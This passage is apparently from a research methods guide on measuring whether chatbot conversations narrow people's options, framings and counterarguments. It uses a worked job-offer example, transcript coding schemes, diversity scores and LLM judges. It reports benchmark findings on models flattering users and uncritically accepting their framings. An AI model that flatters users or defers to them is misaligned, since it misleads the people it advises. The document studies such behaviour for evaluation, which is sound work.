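Better prompting fixed only some of this. For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert added advice on how to think of objectives and had the model revise its answer after an expert critique, which produced much tidier sets of six objectives each. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 for one decision but fell from 5 to 4.5 for the other. A master list needs completeness above all, so a tidy set of six would make a poor master list. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o mini and may leave out less. The study also covered organisations' objectives, so it applies to one person's options only by analogy.

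An AI draft can still be a useful supplement. Keeney, who reviewed the lists for one of the decisions, called them "better than most individuals could create". Simon and Siebert recommend that people brainstorm first, so that the model's ideas don't anchor theirs, and then merge the two lists by hand. A study of chatbots also needs to consider which model drafts the master list. If the same model talks to Ruth, any option it tends to overlook will be missing from both the conversation and the list, and the researcher won't notice the gap.

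### Telling serious options from passing mentions

Ruth may write down an option just to fill the page. Survey designers often deal with this by adding the word "seriously" to the question. MIGNEX's *Measuring migration aspirations and related concepts* (2019) includes one question on whether people in Cabo Verde had "thought seriously" about leaving during the past year, and another on whether they would go to Europe if someone gave them the necessary papers. Similarly, Ruth might be happy to work partly from home if the hospital suggested it, even if she has never seriously considered it. But people decide for themselves what "seriously" means, and Ruth's standard may shift during an hour's conversation, so more concrete questions are useful.

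Ruth can state the percent chance that she will do each thing on her list, with the figures adding up to 100. If the later start falls from 20% to zero, it has probably left her consideration set. A low figure is harder to interpret. She may give working from home only 5% because she expects the hospital to refuse, even though she is thinking hard about how to ask.

Another test is how much time or money Ruth would spend to learn more about each option. The researcher can ask how she would divide a free hour between looking into them, or let her use part of her payment for a call with a careers adviser about one of them. Real spending is better evidence than a stated intention. However, this test underrates familiar options. Ruth already knows what staying in Leeds is like, so she has no need to look into it even if she is seriously considering it.

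Researchers can also ask the user what would make her choose an option. An answer such as "if his new school would hold a place until August" shows that she has thought about how it could work, whereas "nothing would" shows that she isn't seriously considering it. However, answering the question may revive an option she had dropped.

The three tests fail in different ways, so it is reasonable to count an option as serious if it passes two of them. The thresholds could be a 5% chance, five minutes of the free hour and a condition she can name. These cut-offs are arbitrary, and the researcher should fix them before seeing any answers. Only the percent question is light enough to ask before the chat as well, so it can show changes over time, while the other two serve as checks on the final list.

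### Listing the reasons against

Researchers can use a measure from political surveys to find out whether Ruth still has objections to the option she prefers. In *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, Cappella, Price and Nir (2002) defined a person's argument repertoire as the relevant reasons they have for their own opinion and the relevant reasons others might have for the opposite opinion. During the 2000 US presidential campaign, they asked people to rate each party, write down why they felt favourable or unfavourable towards it, and then write down why others might feel the opposite.

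Each relevant reason earned one point. The Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Argument repertoire* defines a relevant reason as one that people accept as plausible in public debate, so knowing some Republicans didn't count as a reason to favour the party. The scorers did not judge whether reasons were accurate, supported by evidence or consistent with one another. This keeps the measure short enough for large surveys. *Does Disagreement Contribute to More Deliberative Opinion?*, by Price, Cappella and Nir, used a survey of 1,684 Americans.

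Cappella and colleagues found the measure reliable. People who took part in online discussions tended to score higher on the issues they had discussed. The discussions may have taught them new reasons, but people who already had high scores were also more likely to attend. Researchers who study chatbots face the same problem if they compare people who chose to talk to an AI with people who didn't.

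For a job offer, Ruth would say which way she is leaning, then list her reasons for and against accepting. A reason should count if a sensible person in her position could act on it. The rule about public debate doesn't suit a private decision, because personal reasons such as her mother's health aren't publicly debated. Reasons for and against should also be counted separately. If Ruth starts with four reasons on each side and ends with seven for accepting and one against, her total is still eight, although she has lost most of her objections.

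Counting reasons also does little to show whether the opposing ones are good. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 600 people in Britain to write three reasons for their own side and three for the other side on veganism, Brexit or Covid-19 vaccines. Another 1,200 people then rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. A reason for the other side passed if people who held that view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons written by their own side. About 54% of these reasons passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

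The comparison with genuine reasons is essential because some groups give even their own members' reasons middling ratings. Non-vegans rated other non-vegans' reasons only 4.5 out of 7 on average. People who had turned down similar jobs could rate Ruth's reasons for declining in the same way. But Brand and colleagues asked for exactly three reasons, so their test can't replace an open count.

### When asking changes the answer

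The main weakness of these methods is that asking people to list their options before the conversation may itself widen their thinking. Someone who has written down five options may remember them better and raise more of them with the chatbot. The study would then find less narrowing than ordinary users experience.

The evidence suggests that the risk depends heavily on the question. In the internship experiment, a plain request to review the list added about half an objective, and 80% of the students added nothing. The warning had about five times as much effect. A plain listing question before the chat may therefore do little harm, whereas a warning or a master list could ruin the comparison. But those students reviewed their lists straight away, with no conversation in between. *Does reason-giving affect political attitudes?* reports a survey experiment on six issues in UK politics, in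 which writing down reasons before stating an opinion had very limited effects on how consistent, stable or polarised people's attitudes were. This is some further reassurance, but the experiment measured attitudes, and people can keep the same attitude while thinking of more alternatives.

The best remedy is to leave a random half of the participants unasked until after the chat. Let *B* be the average number of options that the asked group lists beforehand, and let *A* be the average that each group lists afterwards. Then

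$$\text{effect of asking} = A_{\text{asked}} - A_{\text{unasked}}$$

$$\text{average narrowing without prior questions} = B - A_{\text{unasked}}$$

In a made-up example, the asked group goes from 5.0 options to 4.1, and the unasked group lists 3.2. Asking beforehand preserved 0.9 options (4.1 − 3.2), and the unasked group narrowed by an average of 1.8 (5.0 − 3.2), twice the drop in the asked group. The second formula works because random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, and because *B* and the unasked group's *A* both come from people answering for the first time. It gives only an average, so it can't identify which people in the unasked group narrowed. It also can't show that the conversation caused the narrowing, which requires another group that doesn't have the conversation.

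A follow-up a few days later is also useful, because Ruth's list straight after the chat will reflect whatever she discussed last, and she may return to some options after a night's sleep. Anything that could prompt new ideas should wait until the end of the follow-up. The questions for the job offer could run as follows.

| When and who | Questions |
|---|---|
| Before the chat: a random half | "What might you still decide to do about the offer? Write down everything you have not ruled out, even if it is unlikely." "What is the percent chance that you will end up doing each of these?" "In one sentence, what question are you trying to answer?" "Which way are you leaning? List every reason you can think of for it, then every reason against it." |
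| After the twentieth message: a small random group | The listing question only |
| Straight after the chat: everyone | The same questions as before the chat |
| Four days later: everyone | The same questions again, followed by: "If you had a free hour to look into these options, how many minutes would you give each one?" "What would make you choose each one?" "People usually leave out options that matter to them. Which others can you add?" Then the master lists of framings and options |

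The follow-up has to take place before Ruth replies to the hospital. In the internship experiment, students who had already chosen listed about as many objectives as those who were still deciding (6.2 against 6.6), but people stop considering other options once they decide. If Ruth lists only one option after signing the contract, that is no evidence that the chatbot narrowed anything.

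## Coding options, framings and counterarguments from the transcript

Asking Ruth for her options before and after the chat can show that she lost three, but not how. The transcript might show some of this, for example that she last mentioned the later start in her second message, that the chatbot had encouraged her to ask for it, and that neither gave a reason for dropping it. To compare hundreds of conversations, researchers need to record such details the same way each time.

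### What to record

The researcher numbers all the messages, both Ruth's and the chatbot's, and lists every option, framing and counterargument that appears in them. For each item, the researcher then notes who raised it, in which message, when the user last mentioned it and how far she took it up. Five codes cover the last point:

- Ignored: the chatbot raises the item and the user never mentions it.
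- Acknowledged: the user mentions it but adds nothing, as in "good idea".
- Weighed: the user gives a reason for or against it, compares it with something else, or asks a question whose answer could change her mind about it.
- Dropped with a reason: the user rules it out, and the conversation contains a reason for doing so.
- Dropped without a reason: the user rules it out unexplained, or takes it up and then stops mentioning it.

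A user can weigh an item early on and drop it later, so the researcher needs to record both the furthest point it reached and its state at the end. Items the user has stopped mentioning are the hardest to code, because people don't keep repeating everything they have in mind. One workable rule is to treat an item as dropped if the user's last three messages don't mention it and the question she is still asking doesn't include it. Three is an arbitrary number, so researchers should fix it in advance and use a larger one for long conversations.

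For an item dropped with a reason, it is also worth recording who supplied the reason, because a user who repeats the chatbot's objection is in a different position from one who thought of it herself.

### A coded excerpt

Suppose Ruth describes the Edinburgh offer to a chatbot, asks "Should I take this job?" and adds that she might ask to start after her son's school year ends (message 1). The chatbot replies that a later start is worth asking for, and that she could also show the offer to her manager in Leeds and ask for a raise (2). Ruth writes that her son has exams until June, so a July start would be much easier for him, and asks whether she could do part of the job from home (3). The chatbot answers that hospital pharmacists mostly have to work on site, and asks what she would like to be different about her working life a year from now (4).

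Ruth concludes that working from home is out because the hospital needs her there. She adds that "it's basically yes or no", and that she is leaning towards yes, although her mother in Leeds will soon need more help (5). The chatbot replies that worrying about a parent is natural, and compares the two salaries (6). Ruth asks what a two-bedroom flat costs to rent (7). The chatbot gives some figures and adds that the higher rent would absorb most of the extra pay (8). Ruth asks whether the cheaper areas have good schools (9). The chatbot names two areas and offers to draw up a table of the pros and cons of accepting and declining (10), and Ruth says yes, please (11).

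| Item | Raised by, message | Furthest Ruth took it | State at message 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option: accept | Ruth, 1 | Weighed | Still live |
| Option: decline | Ruth, 1 | Weighed | Still live |
| Option: ask for a later start | Ruth, 1 | Weighed | Dropped without a reason after message 3 |
| Option: ask for a raise in Leeds | Chatbot, 2 | Ignored | Never taken up |
| Option: work partly from home | Ruth, 3 | Weighed | Dropped in message 5, with a reason from the chatbot |
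| Framing: should I take the job, yes or no? | Ruth, 1 | Used throughout | Still live |
| Framing: what should be different in a year? | Chatbot, 4 | Ignored | Never taken up |
| Counterargument: her mother will need help | Ruth, 5 | Acknowledged | Dropped without a reason |
| Counterargument: rent would absorb the extra pay | Chatbot, 8 | Weighed | Still live |

Ruth leans toward accepting, so the two counterarguments are reasons against it. Her mother's needs count only as acknowledged because Ruth mentions them without saying how much they matter.

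Ruth took up four options and ended with two. She dropped working from home for a reason but just stopped mentioning the later start, and counting options would miss this difference. The later start is therefore the one to ask her about afterwards. Her reason for dropping working from home also needs checking. If the Edinburgh hospital does let pharmacists do paperwork from home, she gave up the idea because of a mistake by the chatbot.

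The table lists asking for a raise as the chatbot's idea, although Ruth had thought of it on the first evening. "Raised by" records who brought up an idea in the conversation, who may not be the person who thought of it first. Ruth may have ignored the suggestion because it was new and unwelcome, or because she had already thought about it for an hour. Her list from before the chat would help show which.

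A quicker method is to label whole turns as opening up or narrowing the problem, much as DiscoverLLM, a method for training models, separates divergent from convergent turns. But those labels alone wouldn't show which option dropped out of the conversation.

### Counting thoughts and elaborations

*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest existing instrument, which comes from the Delft group that studied lopsided conversations. It sorts thoughts into much the same categories: internal (feelings and values), external (facts, constraints and other people), experiential (the past) and other.

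A language model first splits what a person has written into main thoughts and elaborations. An elaboration is a justification or detail that deepens a thought without adding a new one. "The pay is better" would be a main thought, and "I could clear my overdraft by Christmas" an elaboration of it. Let *T* be the set of main thoughts, *C(t)* the category of a thought, and *E* the set of elaborations attached to it. The breadth of category *k* and the depth of thought *i* are

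$$B_k = |\{t_i \in T : C(t_i) = k\}| \qquad\qquad D_i = 1 + |E_i|$$

Breadth is thus the number of distinct thoughts in the category. Depth is one for the thought itself plus one for each elaboration. Adding up the depths in a category gives the fixation indicator, and dividing that by breadth gives the average depth:

$$S_k = \sum_{i:\,C(t_i)=k} D_i = B_k + \sum_{i:\,C(t_i)=k} |E_i| \qquad\qquad \bar{D}_k = \frac{S_k}{B_k}$$

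An empty category gets an average depth of 0. Suppose Ruth writes about salary with three elaborations, rents with two and schools with one, and then mentions that the new work sounds exciting. Her external category has a breadth of 3, a fixation score of 9 and an average depth of 3. Her internal category scores 1 on all three measures, and her experiential category scores 0.

The agent uses these numbers to choose its next question. With a fixed probability, it explores by asking a scripted question about the category that has received the least attention, in this case past experience. Otherwise, it asks a follow-up about a thin thought. It asks less about thoughts that have already drawn short answers, and it never suggests a solution.

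Separating thoughts from elaborations would help in coding ordinary chats, since an elaboration is good evidence that someone is weighing an item. The fixation indicator is harder to interpret. A person with nine separate thoughts about external matters scores 9, and so does a person with a single thought and eight elaborations, though only the second person is stuck on one point. The score also rises with how much a person writes, so comparisons between people should use each category's share of the total.

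The categories also describe kinds of consideration and leave out options, framings and the direction of an argument. Ruth could have a balanced profile, writing equally about her feelings, the rents and her last move, while considering only whether to accept or decline. She could also consider five options and discuss them all in terms of money. To measure narrowing in the sense used here, researchers would have to count distinct options, framings and counterarguments instead of the agent's categories, and record who raised each one.

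#### The trial

Tarvirdians and colleagues tested the agent on 128 people facing a big life decision, such as quitting a job or moving to another country. Participants first wrote down their thoughts alone. Half then talked to the adaptive agent for at least ten turns. The others talked to a baseline agent that used the same language model and had the same aims, including broadening the person's thinking, but kept no profile of their thoughts.

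The outcome measures were participants' ratings and a count of words that a standard dictionary associates with cognitive, emotional or intuitive processing. People who talked to the baseline agent used markedly more cognitive language than emotional or intuitive language, while those who talked to the adaptive agent used roughly equal amounts of all three. About 72% of the adaptive group agreed that the questions had helped them integrate head, heart and gut, compared with 44% of the baseline group. Similar shares of both groups (72% and 79%) said the questions had helped them elaborate.

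The baseline agent also made people's profiles more alike, even though it was instructed to seek breadth. In their unaided writing, 73 participants were reserved, 24 wrote mostly in intuitive terms and 31 wrote mostly in emotional terms. After talking to the baseline agent, all three groups had moved towards the same profile, with cognitive language highest.

Part of the convergence may be a statistical effect, because people selected for an extreme score usually score closer to average the next time, whatever happens in between. In the intuitive group, intuitive language fell by 1.60 standard deviations with the baseline agent and by 1.86 with the adaptive agent. The agents differed more clearly in their effect on cognitive language, which rose in every group with the baseline agent and hardly changed with the adaptive one.

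The trial measured word use and opinions of the agent, so its results don't test the breadth formula or show whether people with a higher breadth score have more options in mind.

### Scoring the chatbot's side

Other instruments score the model's replies. The most relevant is framing acceptance, the share of replies that work within the user's framing without questioning it. In Ruth's excerpt, replies 6, 8 and 10 clearly accept the framing, while reply 4 offers a different question. Reply 2 mentions a raise in Leeds but doesn't challenge the yes-or-no choice, so a strict coder would report 80% (four out of five) and a lenient one 60%.

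*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure as part of ELEPHANT, a set of tests for replies that protect a user's self-image too much. In one example, a longboarder asks how to become more fearless after some bad falls and nearly being hit by a car. A reply that accepts the framing gives tips on confidence, while one that questions it might point out that the fear is useful. On 3,027 real requests for personal advice, an average of 90% of replies from eight models accepted the framing, compared with 60% of replies from human advisers.

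Those rates are out of date because they describe models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The human figure still matters because it shows that people also accept the framing most of the time, and often the framing is fine. ELEPHANT also found that instructions could lower GPT-4o's score considerably, but that many of the resulting challenges were superficial. A falling score is therefore weak evidence that a user is getting a useful new way to see the problem.

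#### High scores for good replies

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested whether ELEPHANT's scores separate good replies from bad ones. They had a model answer 50 of ELEPHANT's questions in six styles. Five styles had to reach the conclusion the evidence supported and differed only in delivery. The sixth flattered the user and agreed regardless of the evidence. The framing score flagged 96% of the flattering replies, but also 70% to 96% of the correct ones, depending on the style. It flagged correct replies that built on the user's own goal exactly as often as flattering ones.

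In another experiment, they wrote pairs of warm replies to the same 50 questions. Both replies in a pair had the same opening and reasoning, but one ended with the supported conclusion and the other with praise. The framing score flagged 10% of the replies that ended with the conclusion and 88% of those that ended with praise. In the other experiment, it flagged 70% of warm, correct replies to the same questions, so the score seems to depend heavily on how a reply is worded.

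The finding doesn't show that the labels are wrong. When Ruth asks about rents, an answer about rents stays within her framing and is what she needs. Framing acceptance therefore describes a reply fairly but is a poor measure of its quality. The rate over a whole conversation is more informative, because 100% would mean that the chatbot never questioned whether the choice had to be between yes and no.

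Trying to minimise the framing score can also make replies worse. When Pulipaka and colleagues told a model to challenge the user's premise wherever possible and show no sympathy, the score fell to 19%, but their judge rated 56.5% of the replies as failing to respond properly to what the user had shared. Their benchmark, FIGS, therefore scores holding to the evidence separately from acknowledging the person, using simulated conversations with five model replies each. Of the failures to hold to the evidence that its judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a test of single replies would have missed them. However, four fifths of all replies come after the first, and many of the simulated users press harder as they go.

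#### Receptiveness and deference

A chatbot can also raise its sycophancy score by being courteous while it disagrees. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied conversational receptiveness, which means showing willingness to engage with someone's view without necessarily sharing it. They took Reddit comments telling a poster that he or she was in the wrong and had a model rewrite them to be more receptive. The rewrites kept the verdict 97.9% of the time but scored as much more sycophantic. Most of the increase came from validation and positivity scores, with smaller rises for indirectness and framing.

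In an experiment with 200 people, readers rated the receptive rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher for quality than the originals on a seven-point scale, and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the rewrites. A chatbot that told Ruth it could see why the offer appealed to her, and then asked about the raise in Leeds, might do more to widen her thinking than a blunt one, but a score that penalises courtesy would rank it lower.

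Isley and colleagues measured deference to the user in another way. They gave a model the same dispute twice, once in the user's own words and once as a neutral third-person account, and checked whether it blamed the user less in the first version. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive made it more deferential by this measure. Having it settle its judgement first, then revise the wording, made it more receptive with almost no change in deference.

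The same design could show how much a framing narrows a model's replies. A researcher could give the model Ruth's situation both with "Should I take this job?" and as a neutral account with no question, then compare the options it lists. If nine of ten replies to the neutral account suggested asking for a later start, but only three of ten replies to Ruth's version did, her wording would be making the model less likely to suggest that option.

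#### Apps and developer access

Researchers usually send questions to a model through its API, a channel for software developers, while most people use an app or website. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, submitted 1,000 posts from the same forum through both. ChatGPT's framing score was 29.9 percentage points higher in its consumer interface. Gemini's was 4.5 points lower there, and DeepSeek's hardly differed. A study of users like Ruth should therefore collect replies from the product they use.

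#### Support for human agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of behaviour, testing models on six behaviours that support human agency. It defines agency as a person's capacity to shape the future deliberately through action. Each of 25 models answered 500 simulated messages per behaviour. Another model scored every answer, starting from ten points and deducting for listed faults.

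| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out a crucial fact | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Holds an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with gains such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a dense paragraph with one false claim in it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
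| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance towards an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes that the model become a partner or a professional adviser | 33.0% |

The averages include models dating back to early 2024, and the newest in the study did far better at asking clarifying questions, scoring 62% to 81%. Deferring decisions is the behaviour most relevant to Ruth. The typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. But a model could score well on it without widening her options, by telling her that only she can decide whether to accept or decline. None of the six behaviours depends on how many alternatives the model mentions.

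#### What the scores leave out

All of these scores describe what the model wrote, which may differ from what the user considers. In the excerpt, the chatbot offered Ruth a new framing in message 4, which would lower its framing acceptance score, but she ignored it. ELEPHANT and HumanAgencyBench score answers to single messages, and the people in the FIGS conversations are simulated, so researchers have no user whose options they could count. Isley and colleagues asked real people, but about which reply they preferred. If another measure shows that a user's options narrowed, these scores can help explain why.

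Researchers can score the user's own words for integrative complexity, an older psychological measure that Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock used to study leaders' statements during international crises. It rates a passage from 1 to 7. A passage that takes one view of an issue scores 1, one that recognises several perspectives scores about 3, and higher scores require the writer to connect them. "It pays more" would score 1. "It pays more, but my son would have to change schools" would score about 3. Ruth would score higher for seeing a question from several sides even if she had only two options, which a count of options would miss. However, the method needs trained coders and passages of some length. A typed question about rents would score 1 however carefully she was thinking.

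### Getting coders to agree

Two people should code each transcript separately, so that their disagreements show, and without knowing which study group the conversation came from. It helps to check their agreement both on which items they list and on how they code each item's uptake. If one coder lists seven items and the other lists the same seven plus four more, perfect agreement on the uptake of the shared seven would hide the larger disagreement about which items to list.

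Simple percentages flatter the coders when one code is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 items as weighed, and they give 90 items the same label. Two people who each marked 10 items at random would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, despite 90% agreement. The two coders agree on just 5 of the 15 items that either of them marked as weighed.

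Paraphrases cause many of the disagreements over lists. "Ask for a later start", "begin in July" and "see if they'll wait until the exams are over" are one option at the level of detail used here. A simple test is whether doing one would amount to doing the other. Embeddings can speed up the work by finding phrases with similar meanings, but phrases on the same subject often have similar embeddings even when they recommend opposite things, such as "accept the offer" and "turn down the offer", so a person should approve each merger. Too much merging hides real alternatives, while too little inflates breadth and, if the chatbot is wordier than the user, exaggerates the chatbot's share of the ideas.

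### Using an LLM judge

Coding thousands of conversations by hand is rarely practical, so researchers use LLM judges, which often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. For ELEPHANT, three annotators labelled 150 replies per measure, and the judge's agreement with their majority vote had a kappa of at least 0.65. On the validation examples in FIGS, the judge agreed with human labels better than people agreed among themselves (0.75 against 0.60 for holding to the evidence), but on fresh examples its agreement was 0.63. This drop is a good reason to set aside some human-coded transcripts until the judge's instructions are final.

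Agreement among people can be poor. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, each person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, and the LLM judge's agreement with the average person was 0.58. The judge's result is respectable, but the low agreement among people suggests that they don't share a clear idea of what they are rating. "Weighed" could have the same problem if the codebook defines it loosely.

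The choice of judge model can change the result. In a separate test of factual questions, Pulipaka and colleagues had two models grade identical answers from 400 exchanges. GPT-4o flagged 93 exchanges as sycophantic and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40, but only 29 were flagged by both. A chatbot's replies to the same post also vary. When Klem and Peters submitted each post to a chatbot's consumer interface three times, the three replies received the same framing label for 73.5% of posts. A single labeled reply is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot treats a framing.

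Judges also confuse one person with another. Isley and colleagues found that a judge counted validation of someone else as validation of the advice-seeker. One commenter had told a man that he was in the wrong and defended his girlfriend's right to avoid places where she felt unsafe, and the judge recorded this as support for the man. The original ELEPHANT labels contained the same mistake. A judge coding Ruth's transcript could similarly credit her with an option that only the chatbot had mentioned. To catch this, researchers can have the judge name the speaker and quote the words that support each code, then check a sample against the transcript.

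These errors matter most when they affect one group more than another. If a judge tends to credit users with options that the chatbot wrote, people who talked to a chatbot will appear to have considered more options than people who thought alone. Researchers should therefore have people code some transcripts from every group, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each group and each code.

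### Thoughts that never reach the transcript

Even perfect coding covers only what people type. Ruth may spend ten minutes between messages 6 and 7 imagining the talk with her manager and then ask about rents, because a chatbot can look those up. People also have less reason to type about an option they already understand well. The code "dropped without a reason" will therefore include some options the user is still seriously considering.

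To find what Ruth considered but didn't write, researchers can have her read the transcript afterwards and mark each point where she had such a thought. She will have forgotten some of these thoughts and may invent others. This step should come last in the follow-up, after the master lists. When her list and the transcript disagree, the list is usually the better guide to what she still has in mind, and the transcript to when an option stopped being discussed.

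## Scoring breadth and judging whether its loss was warranted

Ruth's lists and her coded transcript show which options she had and roughly when she lost them. To compare her with hundreds of other people, a researcher has to turn these records into scores. This takes care because breadth has several parts that can change independently. Researchers who study diversity in fields such as ecology and economics distinguish variety (how many kinds of thing there are), balance (how evenly the total is spread across them) and disparity (how different they are from one another). Ruth has five options (variety), she leans towards some more than others (balance), and "accept with a later start" is much closer to "accept" than to "ask for a raise in Leeds" (disparity).

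### Counting options and categories

The simplest score is *n*, the number of distinct options left after merging paraphrases. It is easy to understand and works for both lists and transcripts. But it changes only when an option appears or disappears. If Ruth spends almost the whole hour on accepting and gives the other four options a passing thought, she still scores five.

Coverage measures how many kinds of option she has reached:

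$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{categories containing at least one of her options}}{\text{categories on the master list}}$$

Suppose the master list, compiled from many people's answers, has five categories: take the job as offered, take it on other terms, stay in Leeds as things are, improve the Leeds job, and look for a third job. Ruth's five original options fall into four of these, because the later start and working from home both count as "other terms", so her coverage is 80%. Coverage is useful because nobody can raise it by listing variations on one idea. But the result depends on who drew up the categories. Merging the first two would lower Ruth's coverage to 75%, even though her thinking hadn't changed.

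### The effective number of options

A third score takes account of balance. Let $p_i$ be option *i*'s share of Ruth's attention, or her stated chance of choosing it, with the shares adding up to 1. The effective number of options is

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Taking the exponential turns it into a number of options. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, explains this number as the number of equally common types that would be as diverse as the actual collection. The score is 5 when five options have equal shares and 1 when a single option has all the attention.

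Suppose Ruth gives percent chances before and after the chat, and that in this version of her story the later start just survives.

| Option | Share before | −*p* ln *p* | Share after | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Decline | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Ask for a later start | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Ask for a raise in Leeds | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
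| Work partly from home | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Effective number | | **4.7** | | **2.2** |

Ruth went from five options to three, a 40% drop. The effective number of options fell further, by just over half, because accepting also came to dominate the remaining three.

The formula belongs to a family called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to small shares:

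$$D_q = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

As *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains, order 0 is the plain count, order 1 (the limit as *q* approaches 1) is the effective number above, and higher orders are less sensitive to rare types. At order 2, Ruth's score falls from 4.4 to 1.9. Order 1 is a sensible default for options. Reporting orders 0 and 2 as well shows whether a result depends on options that people gave only a few percent, since those answers are probably the least reliable.

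If Ruth finds percentages difficult, she can rate each option instead, and the researcher can convert the ratings into shares. Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues (2024) did this in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice*, with 240 students who rated sets of ceramic mugs from 1 to 7. Under their formula, each extra point doubles an option's share, so ratings of 7, 6 and 4 become shares of about 62%, 31% and 8%. But in their model, low entropy indicates a clear preference and is linked to a more satisfying choice. A drop from 4.7 to 2.2 could therefore mean that Ruth is making up her mind, which was the purpose of the conversation.

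Shares of attention avoid some of this confusion. A person who is 90% sure of accepting may still spend half her time thinking about the alternatives. The researcher can ask Ruth how she divided her thinking over the past day, or calculate what fraction of her own words in the chat concerned each option. Both measures are rough, since people misremember how they spent their time and write more about options that need looking up. Still, attention is closer to what "seriously considering" means than the probability of choosing an option is, so a study should collect attention shares as well as probabilities if it can.

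### Distance between options

None of these scores except coverage reflects how different the options are, and coverage does so only through its categories. Mean pairwise distance measures difference directly. A computer turns each option into an embedding, calculates the distance $d_{ij}$ between every pair, and averages the results:

$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

A distance of 0 means two options are the same, and a distance near 1 means they have little in common. The score detects near-copies and needs no categories. It is undefined for a person with only one option, so the researcher has to set it to 0 in that case.

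A more serious problem is that losing an option can raise the average distance, because the average favors options at the extremes even when the middle is empty. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, illustrate this with 16 points in a square with sides of 1 unit. Placing four points on each corner gives an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while a visibly better spread gives only 0.71.

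Compromises fall between the other options, so losing one can raise the average distance between those that remain. Suppose "accept" and "decline" are 0.8 apart, and the later start is 0.2 from accepting and 0.7 from declining. The average distance is 0.57. If Ruth forgets the later start, the average rises to 0.8. A conversation that removed every compromise and left only "accept" and "decline" would therefore appear to have broadened her thinking.

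Tests on large collections of text also count against mean pairwise distance. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 embedding-based scores on sets of 10,000 items. Each test varied only one component of diversity (variety, balance or disparity) and checked whether the scores put the sets in the right order. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the right order roughly halved on sentences from Wikipedia, and its performance varied with the embedding model. Su and colleagues advise against using it, though they also found that no score tracked one component alone. Their ranking of the other scores may not carry over to a study of conversations, where a person has five or six options rather than 10,000.

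Embeddings can also pick up differences in style. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, checked for this when comparing 400 product ideas from students and GPT-4. They had a language model rephrase every idea and measured the similarities again. Between 80% and 90% of the gap between the two sources remained, so most of it came from the ideas themselves. In a study of options, a model could likewise rewrite each option as a short phrase of the same form before computing distances. For a handful of options, it is even better to ask people how different each pair is. Five options make only ten pairs, and people will recognize that accepting a job is different from turning it down, even if the embeddings are similar.

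### Combining number and difference

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extended the effective number to allow for similarity. Each pair of options receives a similarity $s_{ij}$ from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). In the version that uses unequal shares, the researcher fills a table with the values

$$M_{ij} = s_{ij}\sqrt{p_i p_j}$$

and calculates the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1 and show how the total divides among independent directions of difference. Near-copies mostly share one direction. The score is then

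$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

If the options have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are the shares, and *V* equals the effective number. If all the options are identical, *V* is 1.

Suppose that Ruth's options of accepting, accepting with a later start and working partly from home have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and that every other pair has a similarity of 0. Her Vendi score then falls from 3.3 to 1.9. Both figures are lower than the effective numbers of 4.7 and 2.2, because three of her options are versions of taking the job. The fall is also proportionally smaller, 43% rather than 52%, because part of the drop in the effective number came from losing a variation on another option.

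The score gives sensible results on small sets. Friedman and Dieng applied it to groups of five captions for the same image, judging similarity by shared words and phrases. Captions by five people scored 4.88 on average, while five captions from a model using a standard text-generation method were equivalent to about three distinct ones.

Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can score highly, so a measure of quality should accompany the score. For example, Ruth would raise her score by adding an unsuitable option such as "become a lighthouse keeper". The score also depends on the similarities between options, which someone has to supply. Mironov and Prokhorenkova found an odd case in which moving one of three points further from the other two lowered the score from 1.941 to 1.916.

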